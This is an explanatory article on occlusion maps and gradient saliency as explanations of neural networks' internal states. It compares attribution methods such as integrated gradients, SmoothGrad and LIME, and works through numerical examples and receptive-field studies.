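# Occlusion maps and gradient saliency as explanations of a neural network's internal states

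## What do an occlusion map and a gradient saliency map measure?

Occlusion maps and gradient saliency maps are pictures that mark which parts of an input a neural network's response depends on. To make an occlusion map, a researcher covers one region of the input at a time and reruns the network. A gradient saliency map shows the derivative of the response with respect to each element of the input. Researchers first made both kinds of map for networks that classify photographs, but the same methods work on quantities inside a network, such as the activity of one unit or a game-playing agent's estimate of its future score.

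The two methods entered research on deep image classifiers a month apart, at the end of 2013. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the network's responses changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, differentiated the score for a class with respect to the pixels. A deep network had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin the year before, but nobody could say much about how it worked. Bau (2024), in the course notes *Salience Maps*, explains that such networks are hard to understand because the computation is too long to follow and the individual inputs are pixels, which mean very little on their own.

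### Units, layers and the two passes

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a collection of units. A unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. In most of the image networks discussed here the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero:

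a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training sets the weights and biases. Afterwards they stay fixed, and the activations vary only with the input and, in a network with memory, with earlier inputs.

Image networks are usually convolutional, meaning that they apply small filters of weights at every position. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network applied 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, to a 224 by 224 image. A pooling step then kept only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, leaving 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. A single photograph therefore produced 290,400 activations in the first of eight layers.

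The forward pass computes the network's activations layer by layer, from the input to the output. The backward pass starts from one chosen number near the output and works back toward the input, using the chain rule at each layer to find how much a small change in each activation would change that number. Training uses backward passes to adjust the weights, whereas computing a saliency map leaves the weights unchanged and carries the derivatives back to the input.

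A ReLU passes the derivative back unchanged where the incoming sum was positive and sets it to zero everywhere else. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four units whose incoming sums are 1, 0, −1 and −10. The derivatives arriving from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, and the ReLU turns them into 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.

### Internal states and readouts

An internal state is any quantity computed inside the network for a given input, such as one unit's activation or the vector of activations in a layer. The term also covers what researchers extract from activations with an added tool. One example is the output of a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the activations. Another is a sparse autoencoder feature, a direction in activation space that is found by a separately trained network and is active on few inputs.

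*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) studies neural networks that play Atari games. Each network passes a frame of 80 by 80 pixels through four convolutional layers and then to a layer of 256 memory units, which carry information over from earlier frames. The network then computes a score for each available action and a value estimate, which predicts future reward.

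A map has one entry per input element or region, so it can explain only one number at a time. This number, called the readout, is computed from the internal state. A readout has to be chosen because the 256 memory units and the 6,400 pixels of a frame give 1,638,400 separate derivatives, which no single picture can show. For one unit, the obvious readout is its activation. For a feature map, Zeiler and Fergus summed the activations over all positions.

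Greydanus and colleagues instead used the squared distance between the vector of action scores on the original frame and the vector on an altered one. This works for occlusion but not for a gradient map, because the squared distance reaches its minimum of zero at the unaltered frame, so its derivative there is zero for every pixel. A gradient map of the same state requires another readout, such as the score of the chosen action.

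Small differences in the readout can also reverse what a map shows. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "dog" can therefore rise merely because the score for "cat" fell, so Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph of a locomotive and a passenger car for which two readouts give different maps, both correct for the quantity they explain. Both vehicles count in favour of the raw score for "passenger car". When the readout is the log-odds of "passenger car" against all other classes, the locomotive counts against it, because it raises the score of a rival class.

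### Gradient saliency

Write r(x) for the readout on input x. Gradient saliency assigns to input element i the derivative

gᵢ = ∂r/∂xᵢ, evaluated at the actual input.

Simonyan and colleagues motivate this with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. There the weights themselves tell how much each pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives:

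r(x + d) ≈ r(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is a small change to element i. A large derivative marks a pixel where a small change has a large effect. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, which is a further assumption and does not follow from the definition. They also point out that gradient methods apply to activities in any layer, so nothing in the procedure restricts it to class scores.

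The derivative measures sensitivity, in units of readout per unit of input, but doesn't account for the value of the input itself. Gradient times input includes it by multiplying each derivative by the value of its element, giving xᵢgᵢ. By the approximation above, setting element i to zero is a change of dᵢ = −xᵢ, which should lower the readout by about xᵢgᵢ. Gradient times input is thus a first-order estimate of what removing the element would do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, describes it as the one-step version of integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a path from a baseline to the input.

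The colour that zero represents depends on how the images are encoded. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average image from their data, so zero was the average colour at each position. In the Atari frames, whose values run from 0 to 1, zero is black.

### Occlusion

An occlusion map replaces the estimate with a measurement. For a region p of the input,

occlusion score = r(original input) − r(input with region p replaced).

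The replacement content is the baseline. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the size of the patch, the stride (how far the patch moves between one position and the next) and the baseline.
2. Run the network on the unaltered input and record the readout.
3. Replace the first region, run the network again, and record the new readout.
4. Move the patch by one stride and repeat until it has covered the whole input.
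5. Subtract, place each difference at its patch's position, and stretch the resulting grid to the size of the input.

Samek and colleagues used patches of 32 by 32 pixels and a stride of 16. This gives 169 positions (13 by 13) on a 224 by 224 image if the patch stays within the border. Zeiler and Fergus used plain grey as the baseline. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the colour of the patch affected the result, and their software offers random pixel values as an alternative. Other researchers fill the patch with content from a generative model.

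Greydanus and colleagues use a bell-shaped mask, with a standard deviation of five pixels, to mix a blurred copy of the frame into the original. The blurred copy fully replaces the original at the centre of the mask, and the effect fades gradually with distance. Over the ball in Pong, this smears the ball's pixels and leaves its exact position uncertain. "Removing" part of an image can therefore mean different operations, and Sarpong and Commey argue that a study should report its baseline and the other choices behind a map along with the map.

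A single unit with three inputs is enough to compare the quantities. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, −1 and 1, and the bias is −1. The sum is 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2, so the activation, which serves as the readout, is 2.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Derivative | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Activation with this input set to zero | 1 | 3 | 0 |
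| Occlusion score, zero baseline | 1 | −1 | 2 |

For the third input, gradient times input predicts a fall of 3, but the activation can fall only from 2 to 0 because a ReLU's output is never negative.

### Signed, absolute and squared maps

The scores in the table are signed. A positive occlusion score means that the region raised the readout compared with the baseline, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Many published maps drop the sign. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the derivative for each of a colour pixel's three channels and kept the largest. Taking absolute values in the table above makes inputs 2 and 3 equally salient, although one suppresses the unit and the other drives it.

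Greydanus and colleagues used half the squared change. Squaring also discards the sign, so an approaching threat and an approaching reward can look the same on a map of the value estimate. It increases the contrast as well, so a region with twice the effect of another appears four times as bright.

The signs in the two kinds of map refer to different changes, so keeping them does not make the maps directly comparable. For example, if a pixel is black (value 0) and the readout falls by 1 for each unit of brightness added to it, the derivative is −1. Occluding the pixel with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the readout by 0.5, so the occlusion score is +0.5, which is positive because the blackness was evidence in favour. Gradient times input gives 0. All three figures are correct, but a reader who compared them carelessly would conclude that the methods contradict each other.

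### What each map costs

Greydanus and colleagues probed their 80 by 80 frames every five pixels in each direction, giving 16 by 16 positions. Each map therefore needs 256 forward passes beyond the one on the unaltered frame, while a gradient map of the same frame needs one backward pass. Their saliency videos covered episodes of 2,000 frames, so each episode would require 512,000 additional passes. Halving the spacing between positions would quadruple the number of additional passes.

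Samek and colleagues timed several methods on one graphics processor. On VGG-16, a standard image classifier, occlusion produced 2.4 maps per second. They did not time a plain gradient, but layer-wise relevance propagation, which also needs only one backward pass, produced 204 maps per second. Both speeds were measured on older hardware. The ratio of roughly 85 to 1 comes mostly from the number of passes each method needs, and it depends on the patch size and stride used for occlusion.

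Gradient saliency has less of a computational advantage when there are many states to explain. A researcher can record every unit in the network during one set of occluded runs and draw a separate map for each, whereas a backward pass gives a map for only one readout. Mapping all 256 memory units of the Atari agent on one frame would take 256 backward passes, compared with the same 256 occluded forward passes as before, so most of the gradient's advantage would be gone.

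The two methods also require different access to the network. Grün and colleagues describe occlusion as treating all the layers below the state of interest as a black box, because the researcher only has to change the input and record the state. Computing a gradient requires every step between the input and the state to be differentiable and accessible to the researcher.

### Causes of a state, and its effects

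Explaining an internal state means explaining both what in the input produced it and what it causes in later layers and the output. For a hidden activation h between input x and output y, the derivative ∂h/∂x describes the input's effect on h, and ∂y/∂h describes h's effect on the output. Occlusion can also measure either effect. We can cover part of the input and record h, or we can change h itself, re-run only the later layers, and record y.

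A unit may respond strongly to one corner of an image, and so have a sharp, convincing map, while the later layers give it no weight. In one photograph from Zeiler and Fergus, the strongest feature map depended on the lettering on a car, while the predicted class depended mostly on the wheel. An ordinary saliency map of the output combines the output's sensitivity to each unit, ∂y/∂h, with that unit's sensitivity to the input, ∂h/∂x. The chain rule multiplies the two and adds up the products over all the units in a layer. Sarpong and Commey describe a method called conductance that keeps the products for one unit separate. It therefore measures how much of the output's change passes through that unit, but it doesn't explain what caused the unit's activation.

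Both kinds of map show where the evidence for a state lies, but not what the state represents, so Bau treats interpreting individual neurons as a separate problem from salience mapping. *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a bowl of ramen that VGG-16 correctly labels "soup bowl". A smoothed gradient map highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. The network may have relied on the eggs together with the chopsticks, or on the shape of the bowl and a few ingredients; *Saliency Maps* concludes that nobody knows. Similarly, a hidden unit that responds to dogs' faces and one that responds to any pair of dark spots on a pale background could have identical maps on a photograph of a dog, and telling them apart would require other photographs.

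## When do the two methods give the same answer?

For the three-input unit in the table above, gradient times input and occlusion gave the same scores for inputs 1 and 2 but different scores for input 3. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give an identity that explains both results in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. When one element is replaced with zero, its occlusion score equals its value times its average derivative over all values between zero and the actual one.

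### Occlusion as an average derivative

In symbols,

r(x) − r(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂r/∂xᵢ (x₁, …, αxᵢ, …) dα

As α increases from 0 to 1, element i goes from zero to its actual value while the other elements keep their actual values. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to one input. The total change in a function along a line equals the integral of its slope along that line.

With inputs 1 and 2 fixed, the sum inside the unit is x₃ − 1. The ReLU outputs zero as x₃ increases from 0 to 1, then has a slope of 1 up to x₃ = 3. The average slope is 2/3, so the occlusion score is 3 × 2/3 = 2. Gradient times input uses only the slope at x₃ = 3, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. For inputs 1 and 2, the slope is constant over the whole range, so the average slope equals the slope at the end.

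With another baseline b, the derivative is averaged from bᵢ to xᵢ and multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ. When a patch covers many pixels, the occlusion score is the sum of each pixel's change times its average derivative as all the pixels in the patch move together from the baseline to their actual values. The patch size therefore determines which derivatives are averaged. When Ancona and colleagues occluded a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

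### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method that also averages derivatives but moves every element at once. Integrated gradients gives element i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂r/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

In practice, a researcher computes the gradient at evenly spaced points between the baseline and the input, averages the results, and multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline. For an image with a black baseline, the points are copies of the image at increasing brightness. *Ablation Path Saliency* (Sagemüller and Verdier, 2022) describes this path as a mask that is uniform across the image at each point, and compares it with paths that switch pixels off one after another.

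The scores add up to r(x) − r(b), a property called completeness. At each small step along the path, the change in the readout is the sum of the changes due to the individual elements, so adding up the steps gives the whole difference. Occlusion scores need not add up to this difference, because each one is computed separately, starting with all the other elements in place.

The kinks in a ReLU network are not a problem here. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that integrated gradients gives matching results for a network of ReLU and max functions and for its approximation with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

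### One capped unit, worked through

Take a hidden unit h = min(1, x₁ + x₂), which adds its two inputs and caps the result at 1. A ReLU network can compute it as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 0.5) the sum is 1.5, so h = 1. With zero as the baseline, the methods give:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
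| Integrated gradients | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Occlusion, both inputs together | n/a | n/a | 1 |

The gradient is zero because h is saturated. The sum is well above the cap, so a small change in either input leaves h at 1.

Setting input 1 to zero leaves a sum of 0.5, so h falls by 0.5. The identity gives the same figure. As x₁ rises from 0 to 1 with x₂ fixed at 0.5, the slope is 1 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Setting input 2 to zero leaves a sum of exactly 1, so h doesn't change.

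Integrated gradients follows the line (α, 0.5α), on which the sum is 1.5α. The sum reaches the cap at α = 2/3. Both derivatives are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each averages 2/3. Multiplying by the inputs gives 1 × 2/3 = 0.667 and 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.333. These add up to 1, which is also how much h falls when both inputs go to zero together.

At (0.3, 0.5), gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients all assign the same unit's inputs 0.3 and 0.5, because their sum is 0.8 and the unit stays below its cap everywhere between the baseline and the input. Agreement therefore depends on how the unit behaves over that whole range. With a baseline of 0.5 for both inputs, the methods also agree at (1, 0.5), but they assign zero to both inputs because h is already at its cap at (0.5, 0.5).

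Completeness alone doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Removing input 1 and then input 2 lowers h by 0.5 each time. In the reverse order, removing input 2 leaves h unchanged, and removing input 1 then lowers it by 1. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over the two orders and gives 0.75 to input 1 and 0.25 to input 2. Integrated gradients gives them 0.667 and 0.333. Both pairs of scores add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues originally claimed that integrated gradients was the only method to satisfy a certain set of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that others have since found counterexamples, and they themselves prove uniqueness only within a particular class of methods and under other sets of axioms.

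### The linear case

Ancona and colleagues compared five methods: gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion of single elements, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes shares of the readout's value backward through the layers. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the readout's values on the input and on a baseline. Both are backward passes that replace the derivative at each nonlinearity. DeepLIFT replaces it with the average slope between the unit's baseline state and its actual state, so it reproduces the integrated gradients scores exactly on the capped unit above.

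On a linear model, r = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … plus a constant, all five methods with a zero baseline give element i the score aᵢxᵢ. The slope is the same everywhere, so the score doesn't depend on where a method evaluates the slope or which path it averages over.

The raw gradient is aᵢ, not multiplied by the input, so it differs from the other methods even here. In Ancona and colleagues' example, two investments produce a capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. Someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar would return far more in the second investment. But the first investment contributed 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, and the second only 10,000. (The paper prints the second contribution as 1,000, which is a slip, since the two must add up to the total.) Both rankings are right, because the gradient measures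 the return on the next dollar, while the contributions show where the existing capital came from.

Ancona and colleagues also claim the converse, that the five methods all account correctly for the removal of every possible group of elements only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that any nonlinear model contains two elements that interact, and this overlooks models that are curved but additive, such as x₁² + 3x₂. Some pairs of methods agree under weaker conditions, as a few small readouts show:

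| Readout and input | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 3x₂ at (2, 1) | 8, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) | 5, 2, 2 | 5, 2, 2 | 3.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1) | 2, −1 | 1, −1 | 2, −1 |

Occlusion and integrated gradients agree when the readout is a sum of separate functions of the elements. The derivative for one element then doesn't depend on the others, so it doesn't matter whether the others change too.

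Gradient times input and occlusion agree when the readout is linear in each element separately, even if elements multiply one another. The example in the table comes from *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023), where x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for a book, a desk and a lamp, and the readout is a score for "study room". The book contributes 3 by itself, and the three objects together contribute another 2. Occlusion assigns the full 2 to each object, because removing any one of them destroys the combination, so the scores add up to 9 although the readout is 5. Integrated gradients splits the 2 equally among the objects. On the capped unit, where the inputs partly duplicate each other, the sum of the occlusion scores was too low.

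In any ReLU network without bias terms, gradient times input gives the same scores as integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Scaling the whole input down toward zero scales every activation by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off and the derivatives stay constant along the path from the baseline to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT also give the same scores in such a network. One could therefore infer little about what occlusion would find from the fact that these four methods' maps match.

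### Testing whether the scores add up

Trained networks are rarely linear, so the practical question is how far the methods diverge. Ancona and colleagues proposed a property called sensitivity-n to measure this. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every group of n elements, the scores of the group add up to the fall in the readout when all n go to zero together:

(sum of the scores in group S) = r(x) − r(x with every element of S set to zero)

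Occlusion of single elements satisfies sensitivity-1 by definition. Integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity-n when n is the total number of elements, because the property is then equivalent to completeness. On the capped unit, occlusion is right for n = 1 but wrong for n = 2, where its scores sum to 0.5 and the true fall is 1. Integrated gradients is wrong for n = 1 and right for n = 2.

The test used 100 random groups of each size from each input, ranging from one element to about 80 per cent of them. It measured the correlation between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the readout, averaged over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The models included small networks for handwritten digits and colour images, the larger image classifier Inception V3, and two networks that judge whether a film review is favourable.

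Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important elements. In every experiment, its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew, though on simple models it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized groups. For larger groups, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. In one digit network, gradient times input matched occlusion more closely than the other gradient-based methods, which suggests that the derivative at the input was close to its average along the path from zero to the input. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of an effect.

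The methods agreed most clearly on a shallow network that classified film reviews. They all gave equivalent scores, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every group size. The trained network apparently behaved almost linearly, with each word adding its own amount to the output regardless of context. It was still as accurate, at 87.3 per cent, as the other review network, which had memory cells.

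A handwritten zero suggests why the methods can disagree. Integrated gradients assigned high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. Ancona and colleagues set pixels to zero one by one, following the ranking in each map. The pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the network's output more at first, but after about 20 deletions the ranking from integrated gradients had produced the larger change. The researchers suggest that the central pixels are redundant, so no single one matters much while its neighbours remain, but removing several together lowers the network's output.

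Two features of the test limit what the correlations mean. Correlation ignores scale, so a map whose scores were all double the correct values would still correlate perfectly. The images also had pixel values from −1 to 1, so the zero baseline was mid-grey, and "removing" a pixel from the background of a digit brightened it.

### Noise in place of a baseline

Gradient and perturbation methods can also agree when the researcher adds random noise to the whole input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the input. LIME also runs the network on many altered copies, but it uses only the outputs. It fits a simple model to them and takes that model's weights as the explanation. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME called C-LIME converge to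 the same scores as the number of copies grows.

When the noise has variance σ² and is independent for each element, both methods approach

cov(aᵢ, r(a)) / σ²

where a is a random noisy copy of the input. This is the slope that a least-squares fit finds for element i. A property of the normal distribution known as Stein's lemma makes it equal to the average derivative over the same copies.

The result holds only if the input elements are continuous, both methods use the same normal distribution, and the fitted model is linear. C-LIME also leaves out ordinary LIME's extra weight on nearby copies, the penalty that keeps the fitted model simple, and the step that sorts feature values into bins.

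In experiments with small two-layer networks and at most 15 input features, SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave practically equal scores with 100 copies. Images have many thousands of elements, and for inputs that large the theoretical bounds differ sharply. The number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of elements for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of elements for C-LIME. Both bounds are loose, though, since 100 copies was far fewer than they required for the small networks.

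This does not make gradient saliency equal to occlusion, because C-LIME adds noise to every element and never replaces one with a baseline. For the capped unit at (1, 0.5), noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 brings the sum below the cap in about 24 per cent of the noisy copies. Both derivatives are 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest, so SmoothGrad and C-LIME both approach a score of 0.24 for each element. Occlusion gives 0.5 for the first element and 0 for the second.

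### One approximation over different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put eight methods into a common form. Each fits a linear model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input, and the methods differ in the neighbourhood and in what the linear model has to match. Six of them are relevant here:

| Method | How the input varies | What the linear model matches |
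|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Vanishingly small noise on every element | Derivatives |
| SmoothGrad | Noise of a fixed size on every element | Derivatives |
| C-LIME | Noise of a fixed size on every element | Readout |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Derivatives |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Derivatives |
| Occlusion | One element at a time set to zero | Fall in the readout |

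The entry for occlusion is true almost by definition. The linear model has one weight per element, and each weight has only one fall to match, so the fit is always perfect. The framework also covers only signed maps that depend on the function the network computes. It leaves out maps of absolute gradients, and it leaves out DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

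Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation of this kind is accurate everywhere unless the network is itself linear. However well a linear model fits the network in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best single linear model over all inputs. For a linear network, this lower bound is zero.

Han and colleagues tested the framework on a World Health Organization dataset, using a network that predicted a country's life expectancy from 20 features. The explanations of 100 predictions fell into two clusters, one containing gradient saliency and SmoothGrad and the other containing occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients. When they set the features that each method ranked as unimportant to zero, the prediction changed least for the methods in the occlusion cluster. When they added noise to those features instead, the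 prediction changed least for gradient saliency and SmoothGrad.

Han and colleagues recommend gradient saliency or SmoothGrad for continuous inputs because these methods recover the weights when the network is linear. Ancona and colleagues prefer scores that include the input because they think an explanation should usually state how much a feature's presence contributed. In the investment example, the first approach gives scores of 1.05 and 10, and the second gives 105,000 and 10,000. The two groups disagree about what an explanation is for, and no experiment on the network can settle that.

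Agreement at one input also doesn't guarantee agreement at another. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that we can learn nothing definite about a function from one explanation of one prediction unless we also know that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable at nearby inputs. For example, gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients match exactly for the capped unit at (0.3, 0.5), but none of them shows that the unit has a cap.

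## How does each method explain a hidden unit rather than the output?

To explain a hidden unit with a gradient, a researcher starts the backward pass at that unit instead of the output. The unit gets a derivative of 1, every other unit in its layer gets 0, and the chain rule carries these values back to the input. Occlusion needs even less adjustment, since each run can stop at the unit's layer. Neither method uses the layers above it, so neither map depends on how those layers use the unit.

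### Choosing the readout

There are several ways to reduce a feature map to one readout. Suppose it has only two positions, A and B, with activations 3 and 1. Each depends on its own region of the image, and covering that region brings the activation to zero. Three reasonable readouts then give three different occlusion maps:

| Readout | Value on the full image | Score of region A | Score of region B |
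|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at position A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum over both positions | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum over both positions | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Covering region A lowers the maximum only from 3 to 1, because position B then has the largest activation. Gradient saliency gives identical maps for the first and third readouts, since a small change to the image leaves the maximum at position A.

It also matters whether the readout comes before or after the ReLU. For the three-input unit in the first worked example, setting the third input to zero lowered the activation by 2, but gradient times input predicted 3. If the readout is the pre-activation (the sum that enters the ReLU), it falls from 2 to −1, so occlusion also gives 3 and the two methods agree on all three inputs. The pre-activation also has a usable derivative when the unit is inactive. But later layers never receive its negative part,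 so a map can credit an input with a change that doesn't affect those layers.

### A feature map and the classifier on the same photograph

For each occluded version of a photograph, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the total activity of one feature map in layer 5, the last convolutional layer of their network, and the probability of the correct class. They chose the feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

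On a photograph of a Pomeranian, the strongest feature map's activity and the probability of the correct class both fell when the grey square covered the dog's face. When the face was hidden but a ball was still visible, the network's most probable label became "tennis ball". In the same experiment, the feature map for the photograph of the car depended on the lettering, while the classification depended on the wheel. In a third photograph, which contained several objects, the strongest feature map followed the faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the difference to the classifier's use of many feature maps. Layer 5 has 256 of them, and the most active one may have little influence on the decision.

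The feature-map test was meant to validate the deconvnet visualisation. A deconvnet starts from one activation, sets the others in its layer to zero, and works back to the pixels. At each layer, it returns values to the positions that held the maximum before pooling, applies a ReLU to the backward signal, and then applies the layer's filters in reverse.

A deconvnet differs from a gradient mainly at the ReLU. In the earlier example with four units, a gradient kept only the first of the backward signals 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, because only the first unit was active. A deconvnet removes negative signals instead, so it keeps 0.4 and 1.1. The 1.1 signal passes through a unit that was inactive on this image, so the visualisation can include structure that has no effect on the activation.

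Occlusion provided an independent check on the visualisation, because the feature map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown there. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the visualisation showed what stimulated the feature map, and that this validated their other visualisations too. Three photographs, with only the strongest feature map tested in each, are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The test also confirms only the location, since a square large enough to hide a dog's face can't confirm the finer details that a deconvnet shows inside that region.

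### A whole layer as a vector

A single readout discards most of a layer's activity. In another experiment, Zeiler and Fergus used the layer's whole activation vector. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and subtracted the layer's vector for the covered image from its vector for the original. They compared the signs of these differences between every pair of dogs. If covering the right eye raises and lowers the same units in every dog, few signs will differ.

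| Covered part | Sign disagreement, layer 5 | Sign disagreement, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random region | 0.107 | 0.073 |

At layer 5, covering the right eye produced about 37 per cent less disagreement than covering random regions. Zeiler and Fergus took this as evidence that the network implicitly matches corresponding parts of different dogs. The gap nearly vanished at layer 7, and they suggested this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

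Location alone could make the eyes look more consistent than the random regions, if the random regions fell in different places from dog to dog. In photographs taken from the front, dogs' eyes fall in similar places in the frame, and layer 5 still has separate units for separate places. Layer 7 is fully connected and has no such spatial arrangement, so this explanation would also predict a smaller gap there. Five dogs are too few to show whether it is correct.

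Gradient saliency has no direct counterpart to this test, because each map needs a single readout.

### Receptive fields by occlusion and by gradient

A convolutional unit depends only on a limited region of the image, called its theoretical receptive field. The filters and strides below the unit determine the size of this region. Some pixels in the region affect the unit more than others, and researchers have used both occlusion maps and gradient saliency to find them.

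Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used occlusion. They studied a network trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene and another of the same design trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run 200,000 images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels in a different place. Neighbouring places are three pixels apart.
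3. Record how far each patch changes the unit's activation, which gives one map per image.
4. Shift the maps so that the unit's position is at the centre of each, and average them.

The averaged map is the unit's empirical receptive field. Its size in the scene network, in pixels per side, was as follows:

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 |
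| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 |

The ImageNet network's averages were within two pixels of these at every layer. A typical pool5 unit therefore responds to about 14 per cent of the area that could affect it, although receptive field sizes at pool5 vary, with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. Zhou and colleagues then used the receptive fields to cut out the relevant part of each image and asked crowd workers to name what a unit's 60 strongest examples had in common. For around 60 per cent of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the examples fitted the theme the workers named.

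*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a unit's effective receptive field using derivatives. A pixel belongs to this field if the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to that pixel is not negligible, on average over many inputs.

Their analysis starts with n convolutional layers that have k by k filters, equal weights and no nonlinearity. The derivative for a pixel is then proportional to the number of paths through the network from that pixel to the unit. A pixel at the centre has many paths and one at the edge has very few. In one dimension with k = 2, the numbers of paths are the binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as n grows. For general k, the standard deviation of the curve is

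√(n(k² − 1)/12)

The width of the bell curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers. For n layers of k by k filters, the theoretical field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. Luo and colleagues counted a pixel as part of the field if its derivative was at least 4.55 per cent of the central pixel's. Applied to the ideal bell curve for 20 layers of 3 by 3 filters, that threshold gives a field about 16 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical 41. With 80 layers, the field is about 32 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical 161. Simulated networks came close to the square-root rule, with a fitted exponent of 0.56 instead of 0.5.

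The ratio for 20 layers (16/41, or 0.39) happens to be close to Zhou and colleagues' ratio for pool5 (72/195, or 0.37), but this does not show that the methods agree, because the first ratio comes from an idealised linear network and the second from a trained network on the images that excite each unit most.

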